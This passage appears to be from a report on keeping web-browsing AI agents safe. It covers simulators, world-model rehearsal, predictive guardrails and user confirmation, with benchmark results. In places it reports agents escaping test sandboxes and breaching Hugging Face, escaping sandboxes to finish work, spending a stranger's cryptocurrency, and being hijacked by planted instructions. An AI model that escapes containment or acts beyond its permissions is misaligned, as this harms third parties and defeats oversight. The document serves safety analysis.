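A site that the operator can reset also allows the agent to learn from mistakes during a task. In tree search, the agent tries several sequences of actions and returns to an earlier state when one fails. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, tested this on WebArena and VisualWebArena with the following procedure:

1. The agent proposes up to five actions from the current state, and the software carries them out to see where each one leads.
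2. A language model scores a state from the user's instruction and screenshots of the pages so far. It gives 1 if the task looks complete, 0.5 if the agent seems to be on the right path, and 0 if it has failed. The software averages 20 such judgements.
3. The search continues from the most promising state, up to five actions deep.
4. It stops when a score is high enough or when it has examined 20 states, and the agent goes to the best state found.

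To move from one branch to another, the software resets the website and repeats the actions that lead to the state on the other branch. The browser's back button would not be enough, because it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

Tree search raised the success rate of an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. On a subset of 200 tasks, the success rate rose from 24.5% without search to 32.0% when the agent could examine five states at each step, and to 37.0% when it could examine 20. Examining 20 states is slower, since it can take up to 20 times as many calls to the language model.

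On a replica of the airline's site, the search could buy the Light ticket, read the confirmation page, reset the site and buy the Flex ticket to compare. On the real site, the user would pay for both tickets, and the search could place a third order if it repeated its earlier actions to return to a state. Koh and colleagues accept that outside a replica the search must exclude destructive actions, such as placing an order. They suggest a classifier that recognises such actions in advance, hand-written rules for known pages, or a world model that simulates the branches. WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues compared with tree search, uses a world model.

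Dihan and colleagues' WebOperator backtracks more carefully, by retracing its steps in a second browser tab and comparing the result with a saved snapshot. If the two differ, the agent abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab as it was. This is useful on sites whose pages change unpredictably, but both tabs use the same server, so backtracking cannot undo an order the agent has placed.

### Environments that are language models

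Researchers can also replace the website with a language model that takes the agent's action and writes the response a real website or tool would have returned. If the agent tries to transfer €10,000, the model writes a confirmation message without any bank being involved. *False Prophets* (2026), a study of the security of such simulators, notes that they are less reliable than virtual machines but adapt much more easily to new situations.

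ToolEmu (2023) pioneered this method for safety testing. GPT-4 simulated the tools, and another model-based component checked the record of the agent's actions for unsafe ones. ToolEmu has 144 test cases with 311 tools, covering nine types of risk, according to the survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). A test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox.

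Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu found to be real-world risks. The remaining 31.2%, which the survey calls a false positive rate, is a share of the reported failures, not of all the safe actions tested. It also doesn't measure how many dangerous actions ToolEmu missed. Because a developer can discard an unrealistic failure but can't review one that the simulator never produced, ToolEmu is better suited to finding problems than to certifying that an agent has none.

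The case for isolation assumes that an agent's judgement is unreliable. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) examined this assumption using ToolEmu's test cases. The researchers tested whether models knew in general that an action was risky, whether they recognised the risk in a specific record of an agent's work, and whether they avoided it when acting themselves. The gaps between these abilities did not clearly shrink in more capable models. The exact size of the gaps is uncertain because a model judged which actions were safe, but the finding supports the engineers' view that an agent may know about a danger and still not avoid it.

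Simulators from 2026 simulate much more than earlier ones and are used mainly for training. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on 1.06 million sequences of actions and pages, most of them from real websites. The simulator can sustain a session for more than 30 steps. An agent then completed tasks inside it, and 8,000 of the successful runs were used to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. That model's success rate on WebArena rose from 9.8% to 20.7%. WebArena is a replica, so the result does not establish how the trained model would behave on live sites.

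WebWorld was less helpful for choosing actions during a task. On MiniWoB++, a set of simplified web tasks, simulating three candidate actions at each step raised the success rate from 64.3% to 67.5% at best. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such models are more valuable for producing training data. They also found that WebWorld tends to predict overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action. It might, for example, show a booking confirmation where the real airline would have declined the card. An agent trained on such pages gets little practice handling refusals, which is where the Medicare agent went wrong.

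This way of keeping agents off the live web also required running other software on it first. WebWorld's developers collected about 293,000 of the sequences with crawlers that chose actions at random on real sites, including clicking buttons and filling in forms. They say that they applied safety checks and respected robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages crawlers should avoid. But robots.txt doesn't control what happens when a crawler presses a button on a page it is allowed to visit.

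The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends simulation to seven kinds of environment, among them websites, Android phones, desktop computers and search engines. The team works for the Chinese company Alibaba and trained the model on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The model predicts the next observation as

ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ),

where c is a description of the environment, o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far, and a₁ to aₜ are the actions, including the one the agent has just taken. If the agent taps "Buy Now" on a simulated phone, the model writes the checkout page that should appear next. The team lists irreversible operations among its reasons for using a simulator where real execution is infeasible.

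The description c can also contain instructions for the simulation. In one example, the researchers specify a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, so an installation downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. A tester could similarly ask for an airline site that times out just after payment, to see whether the agent buys a second ticket. Such failures are rare on real sites, and testers usually cannot cause them on purpose. The Qwen Team reports that training in these simulations produced larger gains in task completion than training in real environments alone, but this claim does not cover how safely the agents act.

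*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) addresses the inconsistency and excessive helpfulness of language models as simulators by using a simulator that is itself an agent. The simulator keeps a structured record of the session, looks up rules that the developers reconstructed from real interactions, and cites the evidence behind each response. It is instructed not to help the agent under test and to reproduce the errors a real environment would produce. It still has to guess when the recorded interactions include no similar case.

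### Tasks that have to leave the sandbox

The most obvious objection is that some tasks cannot be completed in a sandbox. An agent cannot buy a user a ticket to London, for example, if the sandbox blocks the actions that have to reach the airline. Anthropic makes the same point about the containers in its chat product. They minimize the possible damage, but they also prevent the agent from accessing the user's files or keeping a workspace between sessions.

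Defenders of isolation can reply that much of what agents do doesn't require the live web. The model that sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police was carrying out invented tasks, and a copy of the page would have worked just as well. The agent that updated a cryptocurrency prototype could have used a private test network with its own accounts. The research agents did need real information, but many of their questions may have been answerable from saved pages. Developers could have prevented several of the 2026 incidents by isolating agents more strictly during training and testing, without taking anything away from users.

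For real errands, the engineer can keep most of the agent's work inside the sandbox and let only a few actions reach the live web. A filter at the commit point, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, could hold the airline payment for checking. The filter still needs a person, a world model or a set of rules to decide whether the payment should go through.

Limits on credentials can cap the loss but cannot prevent a bad purchase within the limit. An agent with €200 on its card cannot spend €2,000, but it can still buy the non-refundable Light ticket for €140. A limit low enough to block that purchase would also block the Flex ticket for €190. Isolation protects most against actions unrelated to the task and least against poor choices within it.

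### The breach at Hugging Face

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July and asked the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

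OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new requirements, which include stronger sandboxes and network controls designed to prevent a single failure from giving an agent internet access. The company also paused, for two weeks, one type of training on models it intended to release.

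OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. An hour is much shorter than the 91 days it took OpenAI to find the cryptocurrency payment, but it is still too long to stop an email or a purchase.

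The company had switched off its usual production safeguards for the test. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes it as saying that it believes, based on later tests, those safeguards would have prevented the breach. This is the developer's own assessment, and nobody can rerun the event under the original conditions. If it is correct, the test relied too heavily on the sandbox, and safeguards that are unreliable on their own can still be worth having as a second barrier. Anthropic also recommends overlapping defences. It says the parts of its own isolation that failed were newer components it had built itself, while the established virtual machine and container software held up.

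A test of hacking ability strains a sandbox far more than booking a flight does, so the breach does not show how often isolation fails in everyday use. However, agents can also try to escape during other tasks. Anthropic reports that its models have occasionally escaped a sandbox to finish their assigned work.

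## The case for rehearsing an action in a model first

Isolation doesn't settle whether the agent should press "Pay now" on the real site. A person at the checkout can imagine what will happen before clicking, and rehearsal in a world model gives an agent a similar ability. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) makes the general case for placing such a model between an agent and its real environment. The agent can then predict with little effort what a command would return or whether a plan is safe to run, which may help it avoid a harmful or irreversible action.

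### Why the search moves into a model

Gu and colleagues base their argument for WebDreamer on the success of tree search, which helps agents complete more tasks by letting them compare several courses of action before choosing one. But tree search has to undo each attempt before making the next, which Koh and colleagues did by resetting their replica websites. Users cannot reset a live site such as Amazon, where an agent might submit an order, create an account or change the privacy settings. Gu and colleagues conclude that on the live web an agent should compare predicted outcomes instead, and carry out only the action it has chosen.

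This argument also assumes that a model can predict well enough how websites will respond. Gu and colleagues expect large language models to do this because the models have learned a great deal about how websites work from their training text. The researchers also care more about good decisions than about faithful simulation. To choose between two links, the agent only needs forecasts that rank the better one first, and errors about the page layout may not matter. A safety check needs more than this, because one missing detail, such as a refund condition, can make a harmful action look fine.

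WebDreamer uses model predictive control. It simulates each option for a fixed number of steps, called the planning horizon. It then carries out only the first action of the best option, observes the result and starts again. Each new forecast begins from a real page, which keeps errors from building up over a long task. But this correction comes only after the agent has acted, so it does not help if that action was a purchase.

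### The algorithm

At every step of a task, WebDreamer goes through the following procedure:

1. **Propose.** A language model receives the user's instruction and the current page, and suggests several possible actions.
2. **Discard.** A second prompt asks the model to remove actions that are very unlikely to help. The model has to keep at least one.
3. **Simulate.** The world model describes in a few sentences how the page would change after each remaining action. If the planning horizon is longer than one step, a language model imagines a follow-up action on the predicted page, and the world model forecasts again.
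4. **Score.** A language model reads the instruction, the current page and the forecast. It uses the scale from Koh and colleagues' tree search: 1 for a completed task, 0.5 for the right track and 0 for failure. The software averages the scores from several simulations and judgements.
5. **Execute.** The agent carries out the action with the highest average.
6. **Observe and repeat.** The agent looks at the real page and returns to the first step. It stops when the model outputs a stop action, when it reaches the step limit, or when it has repeated an action more than three times.

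Steps 3 to 5 fit into one line:

aₜ = argmax score(sim(oₜ, a)), for a in A′ₜ.

Here oₜ is the current observation, A′ₜ is the set of actions left after the second step, sim produces the forecast, and "argmax" picks the action with the highest score. The limit on repeated actions ends pointless loops, but an agent could buy the same ticket several times before reaching the limit.

### The flight in rehearsal

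Suppose the agent in Lisbon has put the €140 Light ticket in the basket and reached the payment page. The refund conditions are in a collapsed panel. With a planning horizon of one step, WebDreamer might produce the following forecasts and scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Proposed action | Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Press "Pay now" | A confirmation appears for the direct flight on 12 March | 0.83 |
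| Open the fare conditions | The panel unfolds and shows the rules for changes and refunds | 0.5 |
| Return to the list of fares | Both fares appear again | 0.33 |
| Open the hotel offers | None, because the agent discarded this action | None |

The 0.83 could be the average of three judgements of 1, 1 and 0.5. The agent pays because that has the highest score. Everything in the forecast comes true, but the user has a ticket the airline will not refund. The forecast was a false-safe prediction, meaning a plausible forecast that omits the fact that should have stopped the action.

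A more complete forecast might not change the decision. Suppose the forecast also included the fact that Light tickets are non-refundable. The score depends on whether the simulated steps would fulfil the user's intent, and the user asked for the cheapest direct flight. The payment still completes the task, so it can still score 1. Stopping the payment would require a separate question about what the user could lose.

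Rehearsal protects the user when a harmful action would also fail the task. If the basket held a flight on the wrong date, such as 13 March, a good forecast would mention the date and the payment would score 0. The agent can also compare the Light and Flex fares without buying either.

### What the first results measured

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with tree search and with a reactive agent, which chooses each action from the current page without forecasting the outcome. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both world model and scorer, so their success rates are now mainly of historical interest. VisualWebArena uses replicas of websites, while Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live use real ones. All figures are percentages of tasks completed.

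| Benchmark | Reactive agent | WebDreamer with GPT-4o | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 17.6 | 23.6 | 26.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 26.0 | 37.0 | Not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live | 20.2 | 25.0 | Not feasible |

On the replicas, WebDreamer achieved about 70% of the improvement that tree search did, without trying alternatives. The result on Online-Mind2Web matters more for the argument, because tree search could not run there. That test used 100 of the benchmark's 300 tasks, and the gain was 11 tasks. An automatic judge decided which tasks the agents had completed, and it agrees with human judges about 85% of the time.

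WebDreamer was also about four times faster than tree search. On the classified ads site in VisualWebArena, an average task took the reactive agent 68 seconds and 3.4 actions, WebDreamer 184 seconds and 4.1 actions, and tree search 749 seconds and 9.9 actions. The number of actions is the closest these results come to a measure of safety, since every action on a live site could change something. By this measure, WebDreamer is much better than tree search but no better than the reactive agent, which does not plan.

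Some of the improvement could have come from considering several candidate actions, with or without forecasts. To check this, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the scorer judge the proposed actions directly. On the shopping tasks, the success rate was 21.1% for the reactive agent, 22.8% with scoring alone and 29.8% for the full WebDreamer system. These percentages imply a set of 114 tasks, so simulation accounts for about eight additional successes. In the paper's main results, however, WebDreamer completed only 26.3% of what appear to be the same tasks. The forecasts probably helped, but results can differ by a few tasks between runs.

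When the agent looked further ahead, its success rate on Online-Mind2Web fell from 37% with a horizon of one step to 32% with two or three. The model that generated follow-up actions tended to produce ones that would complete the task, even if the predicted page did not offer them. After two or three such steps, nearly every option seemed to lead to success, so the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones. This is a serious limitation for safety, because the user may not discover the harm from a purchase until much later. A one-step forecast of "Pay now" predicts the confirmation page, but not that the meeting will later move to another day.

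None of these benchmarks measures harm. An agent that gives up and an agent that orders the wrong product both fail the task. The reported gains therefore show that rehearsal helps agents finish tasks, but not whether it prevents damage. The scoring rule adds to this doubt because it rewards actions that bring the agent closer to its goal, and on many errands the irreversible step is the one that reaches the goal.

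### Predicting changes instead of pages

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which describes a second early system, opens with the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. The paper attributes such mistakes to language models' poor grasp of what their actions do, and tests this directly.

In one study, people carried out 100 instructions from WebArena. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were then shown a page and the action a person had taken there, and had to choose which of two pages came next. One was the real result, and the other was a similar-looking page from the same session. The models chose correctly 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and people did far better.

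In a second test, the models had to pick the right action out of ten. GPT-4o succeeded 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also saw the page each action would lead to. This supports the idea behind rehearsal, since the model chose better when it knew the outcomes. But GPT-4o was shown the real outcomes, and the first test suggests that the models could not have predicted them reliably.

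Chae and colleagues responded by training a world model of their own. They first had an agent attempt 870 invented tasks on WebArena and collected about 14,000 examples, each consisting of a page, an action and the page that followed. A text listing of a page averages about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and most of it stays the same after a click, so a model trained to write out the whole next page would mostly be copying.

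The model learns to predict only what an action changes on the page. A matching algorithm pairs up the elements of the pages before and after the action and lists those that were added, removed or updated. A language model then turns this list into a short description, which becomes the training target. When the agent selects the Light fare, for example, the target might be "The basket now contains one Light ticket, and the total has changed to €140." The training data leaves out changes that the page doesn't show, such as the airline's server storing a passport number without displaying any sign of it.

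During a task, the agent samples several actions, the world model predicts the changes each would cause, and a separate value model estimates the value of each outcome. The value model is trained on recorded tasks, where step t of an n-step task is labeled t/n. In a 30-step booking, the tenth step is worth 0.33 and the last is worth 1. If the payment comes last, the value model learns to rate it above every earlier step.

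With GPT-4o choosing the actions, this method raised the success rate on WebArena from 12.8% to 16.6%. Tree search reached 19.2% but took an average of 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for this method. The researchers also tested the system with parts removed one at a time, using the smaller GPT-4o mini on a sample of 200 tasks.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 22.0% |
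| No forecasts | 18.0% |
| Forecasts from an untrained GPT-4o mini | 17.5% |
| Trained model that predicts whole pages | 14.5% |

A poor forecast can therefore be worse than none. The untrained model gave no benefit here, although Gu and colleagues found that forecasts from an untrained GPT-4o were useful. Both results could hold if stronger models forecast better. Identifying an entire page may also be harder than judging which of several links is more promising.

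Forecasts that help an agent navigate may still be insufficient for safety because of the errors that remain. Chae and colleagues examined 50 wrong predictions from their trained model. In 42%, the model had invented something that would not appear, such as a product the shop does not sell. Another 24% were correct but too general to be useful. For example, the forecast "the page will show details of the order" is true of both the Light and the Flex fare, so it cannot help the agent distinguish between them.

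Predicting changes has since become a common choice for websites. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, recommends it for long pages on which little changes, particularly for comparing candidate actions. The survey recommends complete predictions for compact environments such as text games, where models have reached about 99% accuracy for a single step. It also notes that descriptions of changes lose their value fastest as the agent plans further ahead. *DynaWeb* (2026) uses a web world model to train an agent in imagined sessions rather than to check individual actions.

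### Sending a bad proposal back

WebDreamer always carries out its highest-scoring candidate action, even if all of them score 0. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called WAC, which uses the world model twice. When the agent seems unsure what to do, the world model first gives it advice in plain language. The agent then proposes actions, the world model simulates them one step ahead, and a judge model gives each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 with a written reason.

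If no action reaches a set threshold, WAC returns the actions to the agent with the judge's reasons for rejecting them, and the agent tries again. On the flight site, the reason might be that paying now would buy a ticket for the wrong day. The agent could then propose changing the date, whereas a plain ranking would have had to choose among the original candidates.

If no action reaches the threshold after a fixed number of rounds, WAC carries out the highest-scoring one so far. This is reasonable when the agent is choosing between menus, because opening the wrong menu does little harm. For a payment, stopping or asking the user would be a better default. The judge has the same limitation as WebDreamer's scorer, since it rates only whether an action would fail, advance or complete the task.

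Shen and colleagues tested all three kinds of agent with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-Plus. On VisualWebArena, the reactive agent and WebDreamer each completed 22.7% of tasks and WAC completed 24.5%, a difference of about four tasks in 233. On Online-Mind2Web, the rates were 12.7%, 14.7% and 16.0%, respectively. With GLM-4.5V, forecasts made a much larger difference on the classified ads tasks, where the reactive agent completed 21.4%, WebDreamer 33.9% and WAC 37.5%. The benefit of rehearsal thus varies considerably with the model, and the gains in the original WebDreamer experiments may not carry over to a newer one.

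There is little evidence that feedback itself helps. On 56 classified ads tasks, adding feedback to WebDreamer raised the success rate from 32.1% to 33.9%, a gain of one task. Chae and colleagues tried a simpler form, in which the agent saw the forecast for its chosen action and could then revise the action. This raised success on map tasks from 11.6% to 13.4%, while scoring several candidate actions and selecting the best reached 22.3%.

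*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) applies revision to whole plans. Its agents call software tools instead of clicking on pages. The agent drafts a series of calls, a world model simulates the responses, and the agent revises the plan until the plan looks workable or the agent reaches a limit. Only then does the agent execute it. In the flight example, such an agent could notice before paying that a Light ticket would not allow a later step, such as moving the booking to another day. It would need accurate forecasts over several steps, which WebDreamer had difficulty making.

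### Adding rules about harm

Rehearsal becomes a safety check when the system also evaluates whether the predicted outcome is acceptable. Researchers use the term "predictive guardrail" for a check that blocks or revises an action because of its predicted consequences. A reactive guardrail is based only on the current situation and the proposed action.

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that has to set up a programming project. The project needs another version of Python, so the agent changes the version that the whole computer uses. This breaks other services that depend on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system, even though the change looked like a harmless upgrade at the time. The paper's guardrail, SafePred, is designed to predict such delayed damage before the agent acts.

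SafePred first uses a language model to turn safety documents into a list of rules. It adds a general rule that actions must serve the user's goal. Before each action, another language model acts as the world model. It receives the state of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the rules, the last few steps and the agent's plan. It then produces two forecasts:

- The **short-term forecast** describes the visible change that should follow immediately.
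- The **long-term forecast** describes how the action would affect the rest of the task, including whether it could create an obstacle or cause something irreversible.

Chen and colleagues made the long-term forecast a general judgement rather than a simulation of each future page in turn, because errors accumulate in step-by-step simulations, as they did in WebDreamer. As a result, the forecast has no intermediate steps to check.

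The world model next outputs a list of the rules the action would break, with reasons. A fixed formula converts the list into a risk score r, and the agent may act only if r is at most a threshold τ. If the risk is too high, SafePred returns an explanation of what is wrong with the action and a suggested alternative, and it has the agent revise its overall plan. Without a revised plan, the agent might propose the same action again a few steps later.

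For the flight, someone could add the rule "Do not buy a non-refundable ticket unless the user has agreed to it." The short-term forecast for "Pay now" would be a confirmation page, and the long-term forecast might be that the user will lose €140 if the meeting moves. The action breaks the rule, so SafePred would direct the agent to choose another fare or consult the user. Without this rule, only the general one applies, and buying the cheapest ticket serves the stated goal. The forecast makes it easier to notice a violation, but a person still has to decide in advance which losses the rules should cover.

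Chen and colleagues compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail, and with a simple prompt to be careful. They used GPT-4o as the agent and tested it on two benchmarks. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks in which an agent may misbehave or encounter malicious instructions. WASP tests whether instructions planted on web pages can hijack an agent.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
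|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred made the agent safer and more successful. A guardrail that only blocks actions usually lowers the success rate, as the safety prompt did here. SafePred also gives the agent an alternative, which probably explains much of the improvement. In one test, an agent was about to enter a made-up password to run a script with administrator rights. After SafePred's warning, it stopped and waited for a person to type the real one.

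The results provide less evidence for the main claim about SafePred, that it prevents delayed damage, because that evidence comes from only three tasks. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these (93.2%) without any guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed the rules in all 44 with the safety prompt, but then completed only one of the tasks.

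The researchers also took the guardrail's rules from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the rules already covered what each test would count as unsafe. The guardrail would not have this advantage in ordinary use. When Chen and colleagues used several guardrails to label individual steps in WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Forecasting did little to help identify risky steps in that test, which again suggests that most of the benefit came from the guidance.

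SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens the agent used per task, from about 133,000 to 248,000, and roughly tripled the running time. HarmonyGuard took about as long as SafePred. To reduce this overhead, Chen and colleagues trained a small model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,500 predictions made by larger models. With SafePred-8B, the agent followed the rules in 94% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23%. It followed the rules slightly less often than with the safety prompt. The training examples also came from OS-Harm, so this result does not show how the small model would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

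### A cheaper predictor of risk

A written forecast is useful if a person or an agent has to read it, but a guardrail that only needs to decide whether to intervene doesn't need one. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail for agents that call software tools, predicts risk directly. Its world model represents the situation as a fixed-size set of numbers, which it updates after every step, whereas a language model has to process a history that grows as the task continues.

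The summary matters because actions that look routine individually can cause harm together. In one of the paper's examples, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link, exposing confidential data. A check with no record of the first two steps might allow the third.

Before each action, DreamGuard predicts the next summary and derives two scores from it. The immediate-hazard score estimates whether the action itself would cause harm. The prefix-risk score estimates whether the steps so far are heading towards harm. (A "prefix" is the part of a task up to the current step.) To train the second score, the researchers marked the first harmful step in each recorded run. That step gets the label 1, and a step d places before it gets

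exp(−(d − 1)/ρ),

where ρ controls how quickly the label falls towards zero. Beyond a fixed distance, the label is 0. The model thus learns to give a faint warning early and a stronger one as the danger approaches.

The software tracks the prefix-risk score in two ways, with a running average over the whole task and an average over the most recent steps. It combines both with the immediate-hazard score so that several moderate warnings can add up to a strong one. If all three had full weight and values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the combined risk would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.76. DreamGuard then makes one of three decisions:

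- **BLOCK** if the immediate hazard is above a strict threshold.
- **HOLD** if the combined risk is above a second threshold, which interrupts the agent for a more cautious response.
- **PASS** in all other cases.

The researchers set the thresholds using runs they knew to be safe. They recorded the highest risk score in each run, sorted these scores, and chose a threshold that few exceeded. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5% false alarms, for example, the threshold would be the 95th-lowest score. This limits the rate of false alarms per run, which matters more to a user than the rate per action, since one interruption is enough to stop an errand. But the limit holds only for tasks similar to those used to set the threshold.

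Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. They then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, which mostly test for immediate attacks and data leaks.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs in which DreamGuard intervened | Safe runs that it interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
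| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On new kinds of tasks, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs, and on AgentDojo it interrupted nearly three in ten safe ones. Its excellent figures for SafetyDrift may come from a small test, since one error in 27 safe runs and one in 27 unsafe runs would produce them. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds with data from the setting where the guardrail will be used. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard achieved a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of the agent's task performance.

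DreamGuard's advantage is its speed. It makes a decision in about 25 milliseconds on average, so it could check every click without a noticeable delay. In the same experiments, SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds per call and caught far fewer unsafe runs than its developers' results suggest.

In an ablation on ASSE-Security, Lin and colleagues had DreamGuard assess the current state instead of the predicted next one. Without prediction, it caught almost as many unsafe runs (76.1% instead of 77.2%) but interrupted 25.4% of safe runs instead of 9.8%. Prediction mainly reduced false alarms, which matters because users may switch off a guardrail that constantly interrupts them.

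Unlike written rehearsal, DreamGuard's small model cannot tell the agent why an action is risky or suggest a safer one, and its developers list the lack of safe alternatives as a limitation. It also depends on labelled examples of harm. The benchmarks contain examples of leaked files, stolen credentials and hijacked agents. An authorised payment for a non-refundable ticket resembles none of these, so DreamGuard would probably let it through unless someone trained it on similar mistakes.

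### Learning to predict by acting on real sites

A world model has to learn what happens after a click. Gu and colleagues could use GPT-4o as a world model without further training, but calling a large model several times before every action is slow and expensive, so they trained a smaller one, Dreamer-7B, on recordings of software using the live web.

The software started from addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and randomly clicked, hovered over elements, typed into text boxes and chose from menus. It favoured elements that had just appeared, such as a button in a newly opened menu, so that the recordings would include chains of cause and effect. When it found a search box, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a suitable query. A larger model then compared screenshots from before and after each action and described the change. The final collection contained 3,160,247 interactions,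 84% of them clicks, from about 1.25 million addresses.

Dreamer-7B performed almost as well as GPT-4o in WebDreamer, scoring 21.9% on VisualWebArena, 35% on Online-Mind2Web and 24% on Mind2Web-Live. Its scores on both live benchmarks were highest with the most training data, and Gu and colleagues expect more to help further. This gives developers a reason to collect more interactions from real sites.

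The model meant for safe rehearsal was thus trained on millions of actions taken without rehearsal. Gu and colleagues removed potentially harmful material from the data only after collecting it, which could not recall any message the software had already sent. Software without an account or a payment card cannot buy a flight, but it can still submit a contact form or sign a stranger up for a newsletter. The paper does not report whether or how often this happened. If one click in 10,000 had submitted something, the clicks in the final collection would include about 265 submissions. The false tip to the Philadelphia police also began with a model trying things out on randomly chosen pages.

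Developers can avoid some of this by collecting data on replicas. Chae and colleagues obtained all their WebArena examples this way. Gu and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer-7B on a further 25,000 interactions from each of the three VisualWebArena replicas, which raised the success rate there from 21.9% to 23.2%. Li and colleagues describe projects in which a language model invents the user, the agent and the environment, so no real site is involved. But such data is less realistic, and a handful of replicas cannot match the variety of a million real pages.

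Training examples are hardest to collect for the actions that most need rehearsal. To learn what follows "Pay now" on a particular kind of site, a model needs examples in which someone pressed it. Software that collects examples on live sites can get these only by pressing the button, which causes the effects that rehearsal should prevent. The examples could instead come from replica sites with a working checkout, or from recordings of people making purchases they actually want.

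## The case for asking a person before consequential actions

An agent should do routine work alone but stop and ask before the few steps that commit the user, so that the person who bears the consequences can decide. An instruction such as "buy the cheapest direct flight" leaves out much of what the user wants and allows, and the agent cannot learn the rest from a model of the airline's website. It may correctly predict that the Light ticket is non-refundable, but only the user in Lisbon knows that the meeting may move.

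On the payment page, the request might read, "Pay €140 for the Light fare on 12 March? You cannot get a refund." This may remind the user of the meeting while they can still switch to the Flex fare for only €50 more. But the request must include the refund condition. If the agent never opened the folded panel and just asks "Pay €140?", the user will probably agree and end up with the same ticket as before.

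Asking a person also helps when an action seems harmless but isn't permitted. The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's test cryptocurrency went ahead because it judged the tokens worthless, whereas a person would probably have told it to leave the account alone. However, most of the agents in the incidents of summer 2026 were in training or testing and had no user available to confirm their actions.

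Asking for confirmation also provides a second barrier against prompt injection, because text planted on a web page may change what the agent proposes but cannot give the user's approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for an agent that operates a remote browser, reports that the agent resisted only 67% of one set of attacks that required it to fetch private data and pass it on. This figure is for the model alone, without confirmations or the product's other safeguards.

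### What triggers a request

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to respond to risky situations in three ways.

| Response | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation | Before the agent finalises an action that affects the outside world | Completing a purchase, sending an email |
| Require the user to watch | While the agent works in a sensitive account | An email or bank account |
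| Refuse | When OpenAI's rules do not allow the task | Gambling, buying regulated goods, transferring money between accounts |

When the agent asks for confirmation, the user can check its work, correct a mistake or redirect it. The second response, called Watch Mode, stays on for the rest of the task. It pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation, but it can't detect whether a user who is still there is paying attention. An OpenAI help page lists all three responses among the product's safeguards.

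The agent is meant to refuse tasks for which OpenAI does not want to rely on the user's approval. In tests, it refused 97% of forbidden financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes ones such as account transfers. One version of Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a stricter default, which requires the user to approve each action. The agent doesn't have to recognise which actions are consequential, but it makes far more requests.

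In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously and handle recurring work through email, text messages and other services. They have their own confirmation policy because they often act without a new instruction. Asking for confirmation is harder for such an agent because its user may be asleep. If the agent finds a flight at 3 a.m., the airline may release the seat before the user answers.

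### How reliably agents ask

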